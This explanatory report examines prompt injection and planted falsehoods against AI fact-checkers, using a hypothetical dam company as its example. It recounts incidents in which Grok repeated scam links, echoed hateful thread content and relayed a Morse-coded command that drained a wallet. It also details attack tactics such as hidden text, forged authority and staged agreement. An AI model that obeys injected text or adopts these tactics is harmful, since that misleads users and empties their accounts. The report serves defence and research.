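Nobody checking a claim would type a nonsense word, but many real claims contain rare terms. The Northmere inspection, for example, might have a reference number that only the regulator and the dam company have published. If the company put that number in a post with an instruction, a bot that searched for it would find few other posts. Unlike Stelzer's post, which had no competition, the company's would still have to compete with the regulator's.

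Grok's searches also picked up false information that contained no instructions. In July 2025, xAI explained that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched, found a viral meme and called itself "MechaHitler" (quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI changed the prompt to say that sources on the web and X could not be trusted on questions about Grok's own identity (Willison, 2025). The company could write that rule because it knows the right answers about its own product, but it couldn't do the same for every other subject, such as dam inspections.

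### Leanings already in a thread

The public bot posted offensive replies on 8 July without any planted instruction. A statement from the @grok account, reproduced by Willison (2025), traced the replies to several lines in the bot's prompt, including an instruction to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response.

As a result, according to the statement, the bot reinforced leanings that users had introduced in the same thread, including hate speech. It prioritized matching the earlier posts over answering responsibly. xAI identified the lines through experiments, including ablations, in which researchers remove parts of a system to see what changes.

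This is the clearest public evidence that earlier posts in a thread reach the bot and affect its answers. But it is the company's own explanation, without published data, and it concerned offensive replies rather than wrong verdicts. If the same tendency affected fact-checks, the dam company could exploit it by filling a thread with scornful replies about the inspection, without including a command or even a checkable falsehood.

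The obvious remedy is to remove the lines that xAI blamed, though the bot would still have to read the thread.

### Hidden links that Grok repeated

In September 2025, scammers used Grok to get around X's ban on links in promoted posts. They promoted posts with adult videos and put a link in the small "From:" field below the player, which X apparently didn't scan. They then tagged Grok and asked where the video was from, and Grok replied with the link. The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025) reports that the links led to fake CAPTCHA tests, software that steals information, and other suspicious content.

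Nati Tal, head of research at the security company Guardio, described the technique on X. Guardio found hundreds of accounts using it over a few days, and each had published hundreds or thousands of similar posts.

The security site WeLiveSecurity describes the scam as indirect prompt injection, but the "From:" field contained a link, not an instruction. Grok repeated the link in answering an ordinary question from the scammers. A model that never followed planted instructions could still have done the same. The scam therefore resembles a planted falsehood more than a planted instruction, although the link may have been an accurate answer to the question.

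The dam company could use the same field to make a reassuring video of the dam seem to come from the regulator, by entering a web address that resembled the regulator's. If a resident asked Grok where the video came from, Grok might give the false address in a reply from its own account.

It's hard to say how many people saw the scammers' links. Tal put the promoted posts at between 100,000 and more than 5 million impressions, according to Notebookcheck, but Grok's answers usually have far smaller audiences. An answer directly under a promoted post may reach more people than one deep in a thread, but probably fewer than the post itself.

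X suspended accounts for breaking its rules, usually after several days of posting. Guardio reported the weakness to X. ThaiCERT's *Malicious Actors Exploit X’s Grok AI to Spread Harmful Links* described fixes as under way and recommended scanning every metadata field and filtering links out of Grok's answers. It is unclear whether X finished the fixes.

### Cases from 2026

In May 2026, an attacker used Grok's public reply to command Bankrbot, a trading bot. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the attacker reportedly sent a membership token to a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, then asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass it to Bankrbot. Grok's translation tagged Bankrbot and included an instruction to send tokens from the wallet. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that Bankrbot treated this as a valid command.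 The transfer was worth between $150,000 and $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026).

This was a direct injection for Grok, but Bankrbot received the command in a post by Grok, which it had reason to trust. A fact-checking bot could make a similar mistake if it treated Grok's verdict as independent evidence. One corrupted answer on Northmere could then produce a second, and residents would see two bots that appeared to agree.

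In August 2026, users made Grok post false accusations about Musk and a call for his assassination by putting the text in their profile descriptions and asking the bot to repeat it. Grok's explanation was a "prompt-injection glitch", according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*. But the incident looks more like the "From:" field scam, in which Grok repeated text on request. The posts soon disappeared and X banned some of the accounts, but xAI made no formal statement.

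xAI also doesn't seem to have solved prompt injection more generally. A researcher told the company in June 2026 that a web page could make Grok leak users' data, and the attack still worked when SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* covered it.

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of a planted reply reversing a fact-check, and there appear to be no public reports of one. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a reversed verdict would be hard to spot and the attacker could have deleted the reply.

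Researchers could get a clearer answer by posting the same harmless claim in many pairs of threads, adding a planted reply to one thread in each pair, and comparing Grok's verdicts.

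## Defences that keep planted text from acting as an instruction

The dam company's sentence has to get through several stages before it can change a verdict. Software fetches the press page, converts it to text and adds the text to the model's context. The model then reads the context and writes the answer. Developers can put a defence at each stage, and AI companies usually combine several defences.

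### Cleaning the page

The simplest way to stop a hidden instruction is to keep it out of the assistant's context. A text extractor copies hidden words because it ignores a page's style rules. Cleaning software loads the page in a browser, which applies those rules, and keeps only the words a visitor could see. It can check whether the browser draws each piece of text, how large the text is, and its contrast with the background. Another program deletes invisible characters, except those that emoji and some Indian scripts need.

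When Khodayari and Acharya opened the pages where instructions had been planted in ordinary page elements, 3,025 of the instructions were still there, and only 236 were visible. A perfect cleaner would have removed the hidden ones, about 92% of the total. On Saxton's page about bin collections, extraction stopped two of the six instructions. Cleaning would have stopped three more, leaving only the visible note.

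However, the hidden attacks that cleaning removes mostly fail anyway. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, hidden text rarely worked, while a single visible page with forged credentials succeeded about one time in seven. Cleaning also doesn't stop visible replies planted in a thread, or servers that send AI systems a different page from the one people see.

A developer has to decide how faint text must be before the cleaner drops it. A strict threshold would delete the pale grey dates and captions on many honest sites, while a lenient one would let through the dam company's sentence if it were printed in a shade that a resident could read but probably wouldn't notice.

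The bigger problem for a fact-checker is that cleaning can remove evidence that browsers don't display. If the Northmere newspaper gave the wording of the inspection notice only in a photograph's alt text, cleaning would delete it. The assistant may also need the publication date, which is often in the metadata, to work out whether the company wrote its press page before or after the inspection. Cleaning can also remove paragraphs behind a "read more" button. Running a browser for every page takes more time and computing power, which matters for a bot that usually answers within a minute.

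A developer could keep alt text and dates as separate, labelled items, but the assistant would still have to treat them as untrusted because the dam company can write those too. The cleaner should also report any hidden text addressed to AI systems, because such text is a reason to be more careful with the page.

### Marking retrieved text as untrusted

Some planted text will survive cleaning, so developers also mark retrieved text to help the model distinguish it from instructions. Microsoft calls its technique spotlighting and uses it alongside strengthened system prompts, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

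Spotlighting can mark retrieved text in several ways. The software can put a boundary marker before and after the text, or insert an unusual symbol between all the words, so that part of the press page reaches the model as "The^dam^supplies^the^valley". It can also encode the text, which the model must then decode as it reads. In each case, the system prompt explains the marking and states that marked text is material to analyse and contains no orders. Symbols between the words have an advantage over boundary markers because they label the dam company's sentence wherever it appears on a long page.

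The marks are still tokens in the same sequence as everything else, so they make a model less likely to follow planted instructions but don't rule it out. Ordinary HTML may have a similar effect, since models followed planted instructions less often when they received a page in that form.

Marking has drawbacks for a fact-checker. Putting symbols between words can nearly double the length of a text, which leaves room for fewer sources. Encoding the text is riskier, because a model that decodes it slightly wrong could read a seepage rate of 20 litres a minute as 2. The software also has to remove the marks before the assistant quotes a source.

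A mark shows where text came from but doesn't determine how the model should use it. In Howard's test with the algebra quiz, Codex wrote that it was treating notes to AI systems as content, but still solved the hidden sixth problem. Howard hadn't told either assistant that the file contained hidden text. Similarly, the press page claims to be the only official record, and a model could treat that claim as data and still believe it.

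### Warnings in the system prompt

A developer can also add warnings to the system prompt, which takes little effort and works with any model. SearchGEO used the same warning prompt for three models, based on guidance from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software security risks.

The prompt had three parts. The first ranked evidence in five tiers and required the model to check that a web domain was authentic. The second required two or three independent sources before the model accepted a claim. The third required the model to treat all web content as potentially hostile and to flag anything that looked like an injection.

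The table gives the attack success rate without the prompt and then with it. Each model answered 44 questions per attack.

| Attack | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 2.3% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Hidden false facts | 18.2% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Misleading search snippet | 2.3% → 0% | 2.3% → 0% | 4.5% → 0% |
| Forged authority | 27.3% → 25.0% | 22.7% → 18.2% | 25.0% → 4.5% |
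| Staged agreement | 72.7% → 54.5% | 34.1% → 13.6% | 29.5% → 6.8% |
| Citation chain | 65.9% → 68.2% | 61.4% → 45.5% | 45.5% → 25.0% |
| **All attacks** | **31.4% → 24.6%** | **20.1% → 12.9%** | **17.4% → 6.1%** |

No attack that used hidden text or a misleading snippet succeeded once the researchers added the prompt. But this is weak evidence that the prompt stops planted instructions, because hidden instructions had worked only once in 132 attempts without it. Most of the improvement in the first three rows came from Gemini 3 Flash, which had accepted hidden false facts on eight questions.

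The results for visible pages varied widely by model. MiniMax M2.7 recommended the product with forged credentials on 11 questions without the prompt and on two with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the number fell only from 12 to 11, and it did slightly worse against the citation chain. Developers therefore can't assume a prompt that protects one model will protect another. Warnings also made little difference to Grok 3 in Schlichtkrull's test.

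A rule that requires two or three independent sources could also prevent a fact-checker from reaching correct verdicts. Suppose the regulator has published the failed inspection and the newspaper hasn't covered it yet. An assistant that followed the rule strictly would answer "not enough evidence", even though it had read the official record. The comparison measured only how often attacks succeeded, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the prompt would block.

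Saxton points out a more basic weakness. The system prompt and the attacker's text are both in the model's context, so the model could follow either one.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers try to train models to choose more reliably which instructions to follow. They teach the model to give the operator's rules priority over the user's requests, and to give retrieved text no authority to issue orders. They put conflicting instructions into many training examples and reward the model for following the right one. When a page contains a planted instruction, the model should answer as if the instruction weren't there, which is close to the definition of verdict integrity.

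OpenAI uses an attacking model called GPT-Red to find difficult examples automatically. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI then uses the attacks to train its main models, while trying to preserve their ability to complete legitimate tasks.

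The most recent measurements come from system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July.

| Test | Earlier model | Newer model |
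|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own indirect attacks, average success | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
| Gray Swan attacks in OpenAI's card, 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Gray Swan attacks in Anthropic's card, 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |

Gray Swan is a security company that runs public competitions in which people try to make AI agents misbehave. The two cards used different sets of its attacks, so the figures don't show that Opus 5 is more robust than Astra. The testing is also not entirely separate from the developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large Gray Swan competition, and its co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as well as staff from the US and UK governments' AI institutes.

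Astra's improvement looks much larger on OpenAI's own test, where the attack success rate fell by a factor of 18, than on Gray Swan's, where it fell by about two-thirds. This may be partly because OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it, so the model had already trained on similar attacks. The tests also measure success differently, with OpenAI averaging over individual attacks and Gray Swan estimating the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works.

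Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. The result applies to Anthropic's own software, so safeguards around the model may partly explain it. VentureBeat reports that safeguards for Opus 4.8 cut the success rate of single attack attempts in a coding environment from 7.03% to 2.09%, and its headline figure for the browser agent without safeguards was 31%.

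### What repeated attempts add

The success rate of a single attack attempt can make a model look safer than it is against a persistent attacker. Gray Swan tested an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, with very strong attacks. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

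These figures also test the earlier formula for an attacker who tries many wordings in a thread, 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 4.7%, it predicts 38% after ten attempts and more than 99% after 100. The first prediction is close to the measured rate, but the second is far too high. Some scenarios evidently withstood repeated attacks while others failed quickly. So if the dam company failed 50 times against a particular bot, its next attempt would be less likely to work than its first.

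### Why robustness figures may not carry over to verdicts

If Astra's 0.21% applied to the 500 people who asked a bot about the dam company's post, only about one of them would get the company's verdict.

That estimate is probably too optimistic. OpenAI's test measures attempts to make an agent do something beyond what the user asked for, and Gray Swan's covers harmful actions such as stealing data, deleting files and making unauthorised payments. The dam company only wants a different answer to the question the resident asked. Gong and colleagues' attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B succeeded far more often when the goal was a wrong answer than when it was a fixed, unrelated output. Newer models may have a smaller gap, but a test of harmful actions can't measure it.

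One experiment in the Astra card is closer to a social media thread. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task without internet access but let them reach a simulated message board, already filled with messages encouraging improper actions such as revealing private information. Nearly all the agents found the board. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed its instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so Sol's rate is not an estimate for ordinary use. OpenAI warns that a test with no failures doesn't show that a model will be reliable elsewhere.

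Training a model to ignore planted commands can make it worse at fact-checking if it also learns to discard useful text. A model that ignored every imperative sentence would do well on a robustness test, but it would overlook a dam regulator's notice to disregard last week's bulletin and might cite the bulletin anyway. To show that they had avoided this, developers would need to report how often the model follows planted commands and how often it discards useful text, measured on the same pages.

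### Detectors

A detector is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks retrieved text for planted instructions. It gives each passage a score, and if the score is above a threshold, the software can remove the passage, block the page or warn the main model. Microsoft's detector is called Prompt Shields.

Anthropic's tests of its browser extension suggest how much such safeguards can add to a model's own resistance, although its chart doesn't separate the effect of detectors from that of other measures. The tests used an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

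| Model | Model alone | With original safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while the original ones stopped few. Attacks on Sonnet 4 with the improved safeguards succeeded a quarter as often as attacks on Opus 4.5 without any. These models are now old, but the gap between the last two columns shows how much the quality of a safeguard matters.

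False alarms are the main problem for a fact-checker. When Google searched the web for planted instructions, most of its initial matches were harmless discussions of prompt injection in research papers, educational blog posts and security articles. Google could have people review the results, but an assistant that answers in a minute can't wait for human review.

Even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms when planted instructions are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean pages. If one page in 1,000 contains an instruction, then out of 100,000 pages it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999. The share of flagged pages that really contain an instruction is

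95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%

Khodayari and Acharya found planted instructions on one web page in 124,000. At that rate, there would be about 1,300 false alarms for every instruction caught. Raising the detection threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more planted text through.

A detector's wrongly blocked pages would cluster on particular subjects. This could do more harm than wrongly blocking 1% of pages at random, because other pages usually carry the same facts as a randomly blocked one. For example, the Northmere newspaper might discover the dam company's hidden sentence and print it in an article. If a resident then asks an assistant whether the company really tried to manipulate AI systems, the article is the best evidence, but a crude detector would block it because it contains the sentence. The assistant might then find only the company's denial.

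A detector could avoid this by removing only the suspicious passage and reporting what it removed, or by judging whether the page quotes the instruction or issues it. Neither fully solves the problem, because removing the quotation from the newspaper's article would remove the evidence, and a detector that accepts quotations needs to be good at recognising genuine ones. Such judgements can be hard. In Nakibly and Babo's results on GitHub, human reviewers rejected nearly all of the AI classifier's attack labels.

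### Isolating the model that reads the page

Cleaning, marking, warnings, training and detectors all make it less likely that a planted instruction will reach the model or that the model will obey it. Isolation limits what the instruction can do if a model obeys it, by having one model read the untrusted page and another, which never sees the page, make the decision.

The arrangement often called the dual-model pattern divides work between two models. In a fact-checking assistant, an extraction model would read each page and fill in a short form, and a verdict model would work from the completed forms. The extraction model would have no tools, so it could not search, send messages or open links.

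At Northmere, the check would start with the user's claim that the dam has failed its inspection. The software would save and number the claim, then start a fresh copy of the extraction model for each of the four pages. Each copy would receive only the claim and the text of its own page.

Each copy of the extraction model returns the claim's number, a date and a stance, which must be "supports", "refutes", "mixed" or "no bearing". The software takes the source from the page's web address instead of relying on the model. It also rejects any output that doesn't fit this form, so if the extraction model writes "report this claim as false" where the stance should be, the verdict model never receives it.

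Suppose the press page's only mention of the inspection is a planted instruction to report the claim as false. The table shows what the verdict model would receive if the extraction model ignored the instruction and if it followed it.

| Source | Stance if the model ignores the instruction | Stance if it obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's list | Supports | Supports |
| Newspaper article | Supports | Supports |
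| Dam company's press page | No bearing | Refutes |
| Forum thread | Mixed | Mixed |

The company's sentence produces one wrong entry, labelled with the company's own web address, and the verdict should still be "supported". In an ordinary assistant, the sentence could have controlled the whole answer. This defence requires a separate copy of the extraction model for each page. If one copy read all four pages together, the sentence could also change the entries for the regulator and the newspaper.

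The company can still get false information through the form. It could write on its press page that the dam passed, and an extraction model that summarised the page accurately would enter "refutes". If the form had a field for seepage, the company could supply 2 litres a minute when the inspector had measured 20, and the software would accept the number because it was in the correct format. If the press page were the only one about the inspection, the verdict model would have no other evidence to compare it with. Isolation thus turns a planted instruction into something like a planted falsehood, which needs a different defence.

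### What isolation costs a fact-checker

A fixed form leaves out a lot. "Refutes" doesn't show that the dam passed 41 of its 42 checks but failed the inspection because of the spillway gate. Users also want reasons and quotations, which a verdict model that has seen only forms can't provide. The software could attach a quotation to the finished answer without showing it to the verdict model, but the dam company could then put its own words, perhaps including a smear, in front of residents.

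Adding a free-text field would preserve more detail, but it would also let commands through again, because the extraction model could copy the planted sentence into it. A bot that users summon in a thread can't easily avoid this problem. Someone who writes "is this true?" doesn't state the claim, so a model has to put the claim into words from a stranger's post and pass those words to the model that decides whether it is true.

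The computing required is easier to estimate. A pipeline that reads five documents for each of ten sub-questions would need 50 extraction calls before it could start working on a verdict.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, extends the dual-model pattern to agents with tools. One model receives only the user's request and writes a small program of steps. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text when a step needs them. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and applies rules about how it may be used. A value from the press page could not cause the assistant to open another site unless the program already included that step.

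This would stop the dam company from redirecting an assistant's research. It would also restrict systems such as DEFAME, which revise their searches based on what they read, because a fixed program has to anticipate those revisions. The values may still be false.

According to PYMNTS, Microsoft's FIDES also tracks how information moves through an agent, and is meant to block indirect prompt injection by fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. Saxton built a simpler version for his home system. Only one part of it may read web pages, and that part has read-only tools. Before each tool call, a small program checks whether the current run has read a page. If it has, the program blocks any call that would write a file, send a message or run a command. Whenever Saxton changes the settings, he replays a set of test calls to make sure the program still blocks what it should. The program could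 stop a page from sending his files to an outsider, but it would not stop the assistant from telling him that his bin subscription was free.

### Whether developers think they can solve the problem

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic described the problem as far from solved when it published the browser results for Opus 4.5. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for Google's security team that a company can't solve the problem once and for all.

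Anthropic's staff sounded more confident by July 2026. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Boris Cherny, who works on the company's coding assistant, called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and said it was very hard to inject successfully. His claim is consistent with the earlier warnings, because a model that resists nearly every known attack can still process instructions and data in one stream of tokens, so there is no guarantee that it will resist the next attack.

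Attackers have defeated many published defences by adapting their attacks to them. A low attack success rate in a system card therefore shows only how a model did against the attacks its testers tried, and the dam company could try others.

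## Defences that test the evidence before the verdict

Even if a model ignored every planted instruction, the dam company could still mislead it with a false inspection result. Developers therefore need a second line of defence, designed to reach the right verdict even when some of the retrieved text is hostile.

### Supplying a fact-check or a warning about the source

Schlichtkrull tested a simple version of this on the 19 models that had passed on most of his 60 misleading texts. For each text he prepared a one-sentence refutation and a "media background check", a critical assessment of the text's source. The table gives the share of texts that the models still passed on.

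| What the model received | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The misleading text alone | 61.7% | 88.6% | 98.3% |
| With a fact-check | 3.3% | 39.0% | 76.7% |
| With a source warning | 0.0% | 15.0% | 50.0% |
| With both | 0.0% | 4.7% | 31.7% |

The source warning worked better than the fact-check for every model. This may be because a fact-check leaves the model with two conflicting statements, while a warning gives it a reason to prefer one of them. Larger models didn't necessarily benefit more from the help. With a fact-check, the smallest Llama model passed along 3.3% of the texts and the largest passed along 20.0%.

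But the models were given this protective text, and it was always correct and about the right document. A real assistant would have to search for a refutation of the press page and an assessment of the dam company, perhaps on the same web where the company publishes. Schlichtkrull acknowledges that attackers can poison those sources too, and that the best automated fact-checkers of the time verified only 60% to 65% of real-world claims correctly.

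The experiment also included no false warnings. If the company published a page falsely accusing the Northmere newspaper of inventing stories, a model that dropped every source with a warning attached would drop the newspaper.

Looking for this evidence takes more searches and more calls to the model. Schlichtkrull suggests doing it only for uncertain or high-stakes statements. At Northmere, an assistant could accept the press page's construction date for the dam and check only its account of the inspection.

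### Earlier fact-checks as evidence

False claims often recur, so Schlichtkrull recommends that AI agents consult a database of past fact-checks, such as Google's Fact Check Explorer. This is quick, and it worked very well in tests by DeVerna and colleagues, where the database always contained the answer.

Such a database is much less useful when the claim is true, as it is at Northmere. Wack and Warren cite a count in which only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's rated a claim true or mostly true. An assistant that finds no fact-check confirming the failed inspection should therefore treat that as almost no evidence against the claim.

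An old fact-check can also mislead. Suppose that two years ago a fact-checker correctly rejected a rumour that the dam had failed an earlier inspection. A search could easily return that article, and the assistant would have to notice the date to avoid applying the old verdict to the new claim.

### Reading each passage alone and counting votes

Isolation, described in the previous section, stops one page from changing how the model reads another. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds a rule for combining the separate readings. In the simplest version, a model judges the claim from each passage alone, and software counts the verdicts. A planted passage can then change at most one of those verdicts, whether it contains an instruction or a falsehood.

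If seven passages split 6 to 1 in favour of "supported", the margin is 5. If an attacker replaces one of the six majority passages and so moves a vote to "refuted", the margin shrinks by 2.

| Passages replaced | Supported | Refuted | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

The verdict is certain to survive *r* replacements if

margin > 2*r*

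A 6-to-1 verdict of "supported" has a margin of 5, so it survives two replacements, but three can reverse it in the worst case, where all three replaced passages supported the claim. New pages usually push out the lowest-ranked results. If the one dissenting passage were among them, "supported" would still win 4 to 3 after three replacements.

The guarantee holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

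Free-text answers are harder to count because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. Xiang and colleagues extract keywords from each separate answer, keep those that appear in enough of the answers, and ask the model to answer using only those keywords. A fact-checker can count its labels directly, but it would need something like the keyword method for the reasons it gives.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, the defended system answered 71% correctly when nobody attacked it, about the same as an ordinary system (69%). The researchers could guarantee a correct answer under attack for 38% of the questions. The defence cut the success rate of the attacks they ran from over 90% to about 10%. The models were small or are now old (GPT-3.5 was the best known), and most of the tests planted only one passage among ten.

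### When clean passages are not in the majority

Xiang and colleagues point out that methods of this kind can work only if useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones. Otherwise, even a person relying on the same passages couldn't answer accurately.

At Northmere, the regulator's list and the newspaper support the claim, the press page refutes it, and the forum is mixed. The vote therefore starts at 2 to 1, and replacing either supporting source would reverse the result. With staged agreement, the company could publish three different-looking pages and collect three votes. Software could limit each publisher to one vote, but it would first have to detect that the company was behind all three pages. Schlichtkrull also notes that misleading documents from different sources often cluster together.

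In a thread, the company can add replies without displacing anyone else's. Each added reply reduces the margin by only 1, so a 6 to 1 majority would still hold after four replies, become a tie after five and be reversed after six, and six replies are easy to write. If the bot reads only the post above the request, it has a single passage and can't take a majority vote.

Passages that don't address the claim don't help, because the method that Xiang and colleagues use leaves answers of "I don't know" out of the count. Six pages that don't mention the inspection and one press page would give a vote of 1 to 0 for the company. A developer could require a margin of at least 3 and have the assistant answer "not enough evidence" otherwise, but that would help an attacker who only wants to prevent a confirmation. In the example with seven passages, two replacements would be enough to do this, while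 reversing the verdict takes three.

### Checking summaries against the underlying records

Voting also fails when no single passage contains the answer. The inspector's log might list 42 checks and record a failure on the spillway gate, while under a separate regulation any such failure means the whole inspection is failed. Neither document settles the claim alone, so the press page, which states a verdict directly, could supply the only vote.

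*DRNOISE* (2026) tested how research agents, which search repeatedly before answering, cope with this kind of evidence. It contains 100 tasks built around fictional business records. In one, the agent must find which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. An agent can work out the answer from certificates and delivery records by either of two routes, but no genuine document states it. The researchers then added one false document that stated an answer, such as a trade magazine review naming the wrong supplier.

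That single document cut the accuracy of four otherwise strong models by 66 to 88 percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 88.7% to 1.0%. In a run that the researchers examined more closely, GPT-5.4 found at least one genuine record in every task, but it averaged 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. It often stopped searching once it found a ready-made answer.

Besides stopping early, the agent in one task named a supplier as punctual even though it had retrieved a record showing that the supplier's shipment, due at 11:30, arrived at 12:06.

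The researchers tried adding instructions to GPT-5.4's prompt. The table's last column shows how often the model gave the false answer on the 81 tasks it had solved without the false document.

| Added instruction | Correct answers out of 100 | False answer given |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0% |
| Verify the answer against the evidence | 28 | 69.1% |
| Check any summary against the underlying records | 67 | 19.8% |
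| Cite at least two independent records | 64 | 21.0% |

A general request to verify helped a little, but much less than two prompts that told the model what to distrust. However, the people who wrote those two prompts knew that the false document would be a summary, and *DRNOISE* calls them "attack-aware" prompts. The underlying records were also all genuine. A dam company that knew the prompts favoured records over summaries could publish a forged inspection log, and the prompts would then direct the assistant to believe it.

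Changing the apparent source had a smaller effect. The model gave the false answer 54.3% of the time when the answer appeared in an anonymous forum post and 82.7% of the time when it appeared in an official-looking audit report, which was no more effective than the trade review.

When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the records at once, along with the false summary, it got 91 of the 100 tasks right, so it could do the reasoning if it didn't have to collect the evidence. An assistant would therefore benefit from software that fetches the inspector's log and the regulation before the model starts on a verdict. Fetching them takes time, so this may suit a chat assistant better than a bot that answers within a minute. The requirement for two records could also block correct verdicts, like the similar rule in SearchGEO's warning prompt.

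### Filtering out evidence that doesn't fit

Software can also look for planted falsehoods by comparing retrieved passages with one another. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, tested a filter called GLAD on RAWFC and LIAR-RAW, two sets of claims with evidence from the web. RAWFC has three possible ratings and LIAR-RAW has six.

A language model wrote five false evidence sentences for each claim in the training data, more than 58,000 in all. One tactic was to cite an invented report, and another was to assert that internal audits had found no record of an event. The false sentences made up 3.1% of the evidence for RAWFC and 7.4% for LIAR-RAW. They lowered the F1 score of a small fact-checking model by up to 15.2% on RAWFC and 46.9% on LIAR-RAW.

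GLAD takes the 20 sentences retrieved for a claim and discards the ten most suspicious. Half of a sentence's score comes from its embedding:

suspicion = 1 − average similarity to the other 19 sentences

The other half comes from its vocabulary. The filter groups the sentences by the words they use, then treats the largest group as genuine and sentences that are far from that group or in small groups as suspicious.

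The filter removed 70% to 86% of the false sentences, but discarding ten of the 20 at random would have removed about half. The filter also recovered 73% to 80% of the lost F1 on LIAR-RAW and did not measurably change accuracy when there was no attack. An older filter, RAGDefender, had detected 94% of cruder attacks but caught only 27% to 38% of these fluent ones.

The most important limit is that Qazi and colleagues put the false sentences only in the training evidence and left the evidence for the test claims clean. The results therefore show how training on bad evidence harms a model, but not what happens when a trained checker reads the dam company's page. Most assistants aren't retrained on the pages they retrieve. The attacker in the study also knew nothing about the filter.

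GLAD, like voting, depends on most of the evidence being genuine and consistent. If the company published several pages in similar language, the regulator's terse list might look out of place, and the filter could discard the best evidence available.

### Answers that show their evidence

Since none of these methods can guarantee a correct verdict, the answer should show residents its evidence. An answer that quotes the regulator's list gives them something to check. If the assistant answers "false" and quotes the dam company's press office, they can at least see who is denying the failure. Software can quickly check whether a quotation appears on the visible page. This would expose quotations that were invented or taken from hidden text, but not false statements printed openly.

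This adds little delay, but readers may not use it. In the experiments by He, Horne and Nevo, wrong verdicts changed people's beliefs even though nearly all the chatbots' answers cited sources. Schlichtkrull cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI, provided they were easy to understand. A short quotation may therefore be more useful than a long list of links.

An assistant should also report any text that appears to be addressed to AI systems. Residents would probably want to know that the company had tried to influence the answer. The assistant should state where on the page the text appears and who could have written it, in case a stranger planted it in a comment to discredit the site.

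### Declining to give a verdict

When all the evidence comes from one unknown source, an assistant can answer "not enough evidence". If the press page were the only page about the inspection, this would prevent a false "refuted". But if the only evidence were a resident's photograph of the official notice, the same answer would suppress the truth, and the company would benefit almost as much as from a false "refuted".

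The assistant can reduce this advantage through its wording. Instead of "not enough evidence", which gives residents almost no information, it could report that a forum user has posted what appears to be a failure notice, that the company denies it, and that the regulator has not yet published a result. This takes no longer to produce and gives residents a reason to ring the regulator. Because it repeats unverified claims, the assistant has to make clear who is making each one.

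### Human rating before display

In X's Community Notes, people already decide which AI-written fact-checks the public sees. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that notes by people and AI systems should enter the same pool, and that only human contributors should decide which ones appear. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025.

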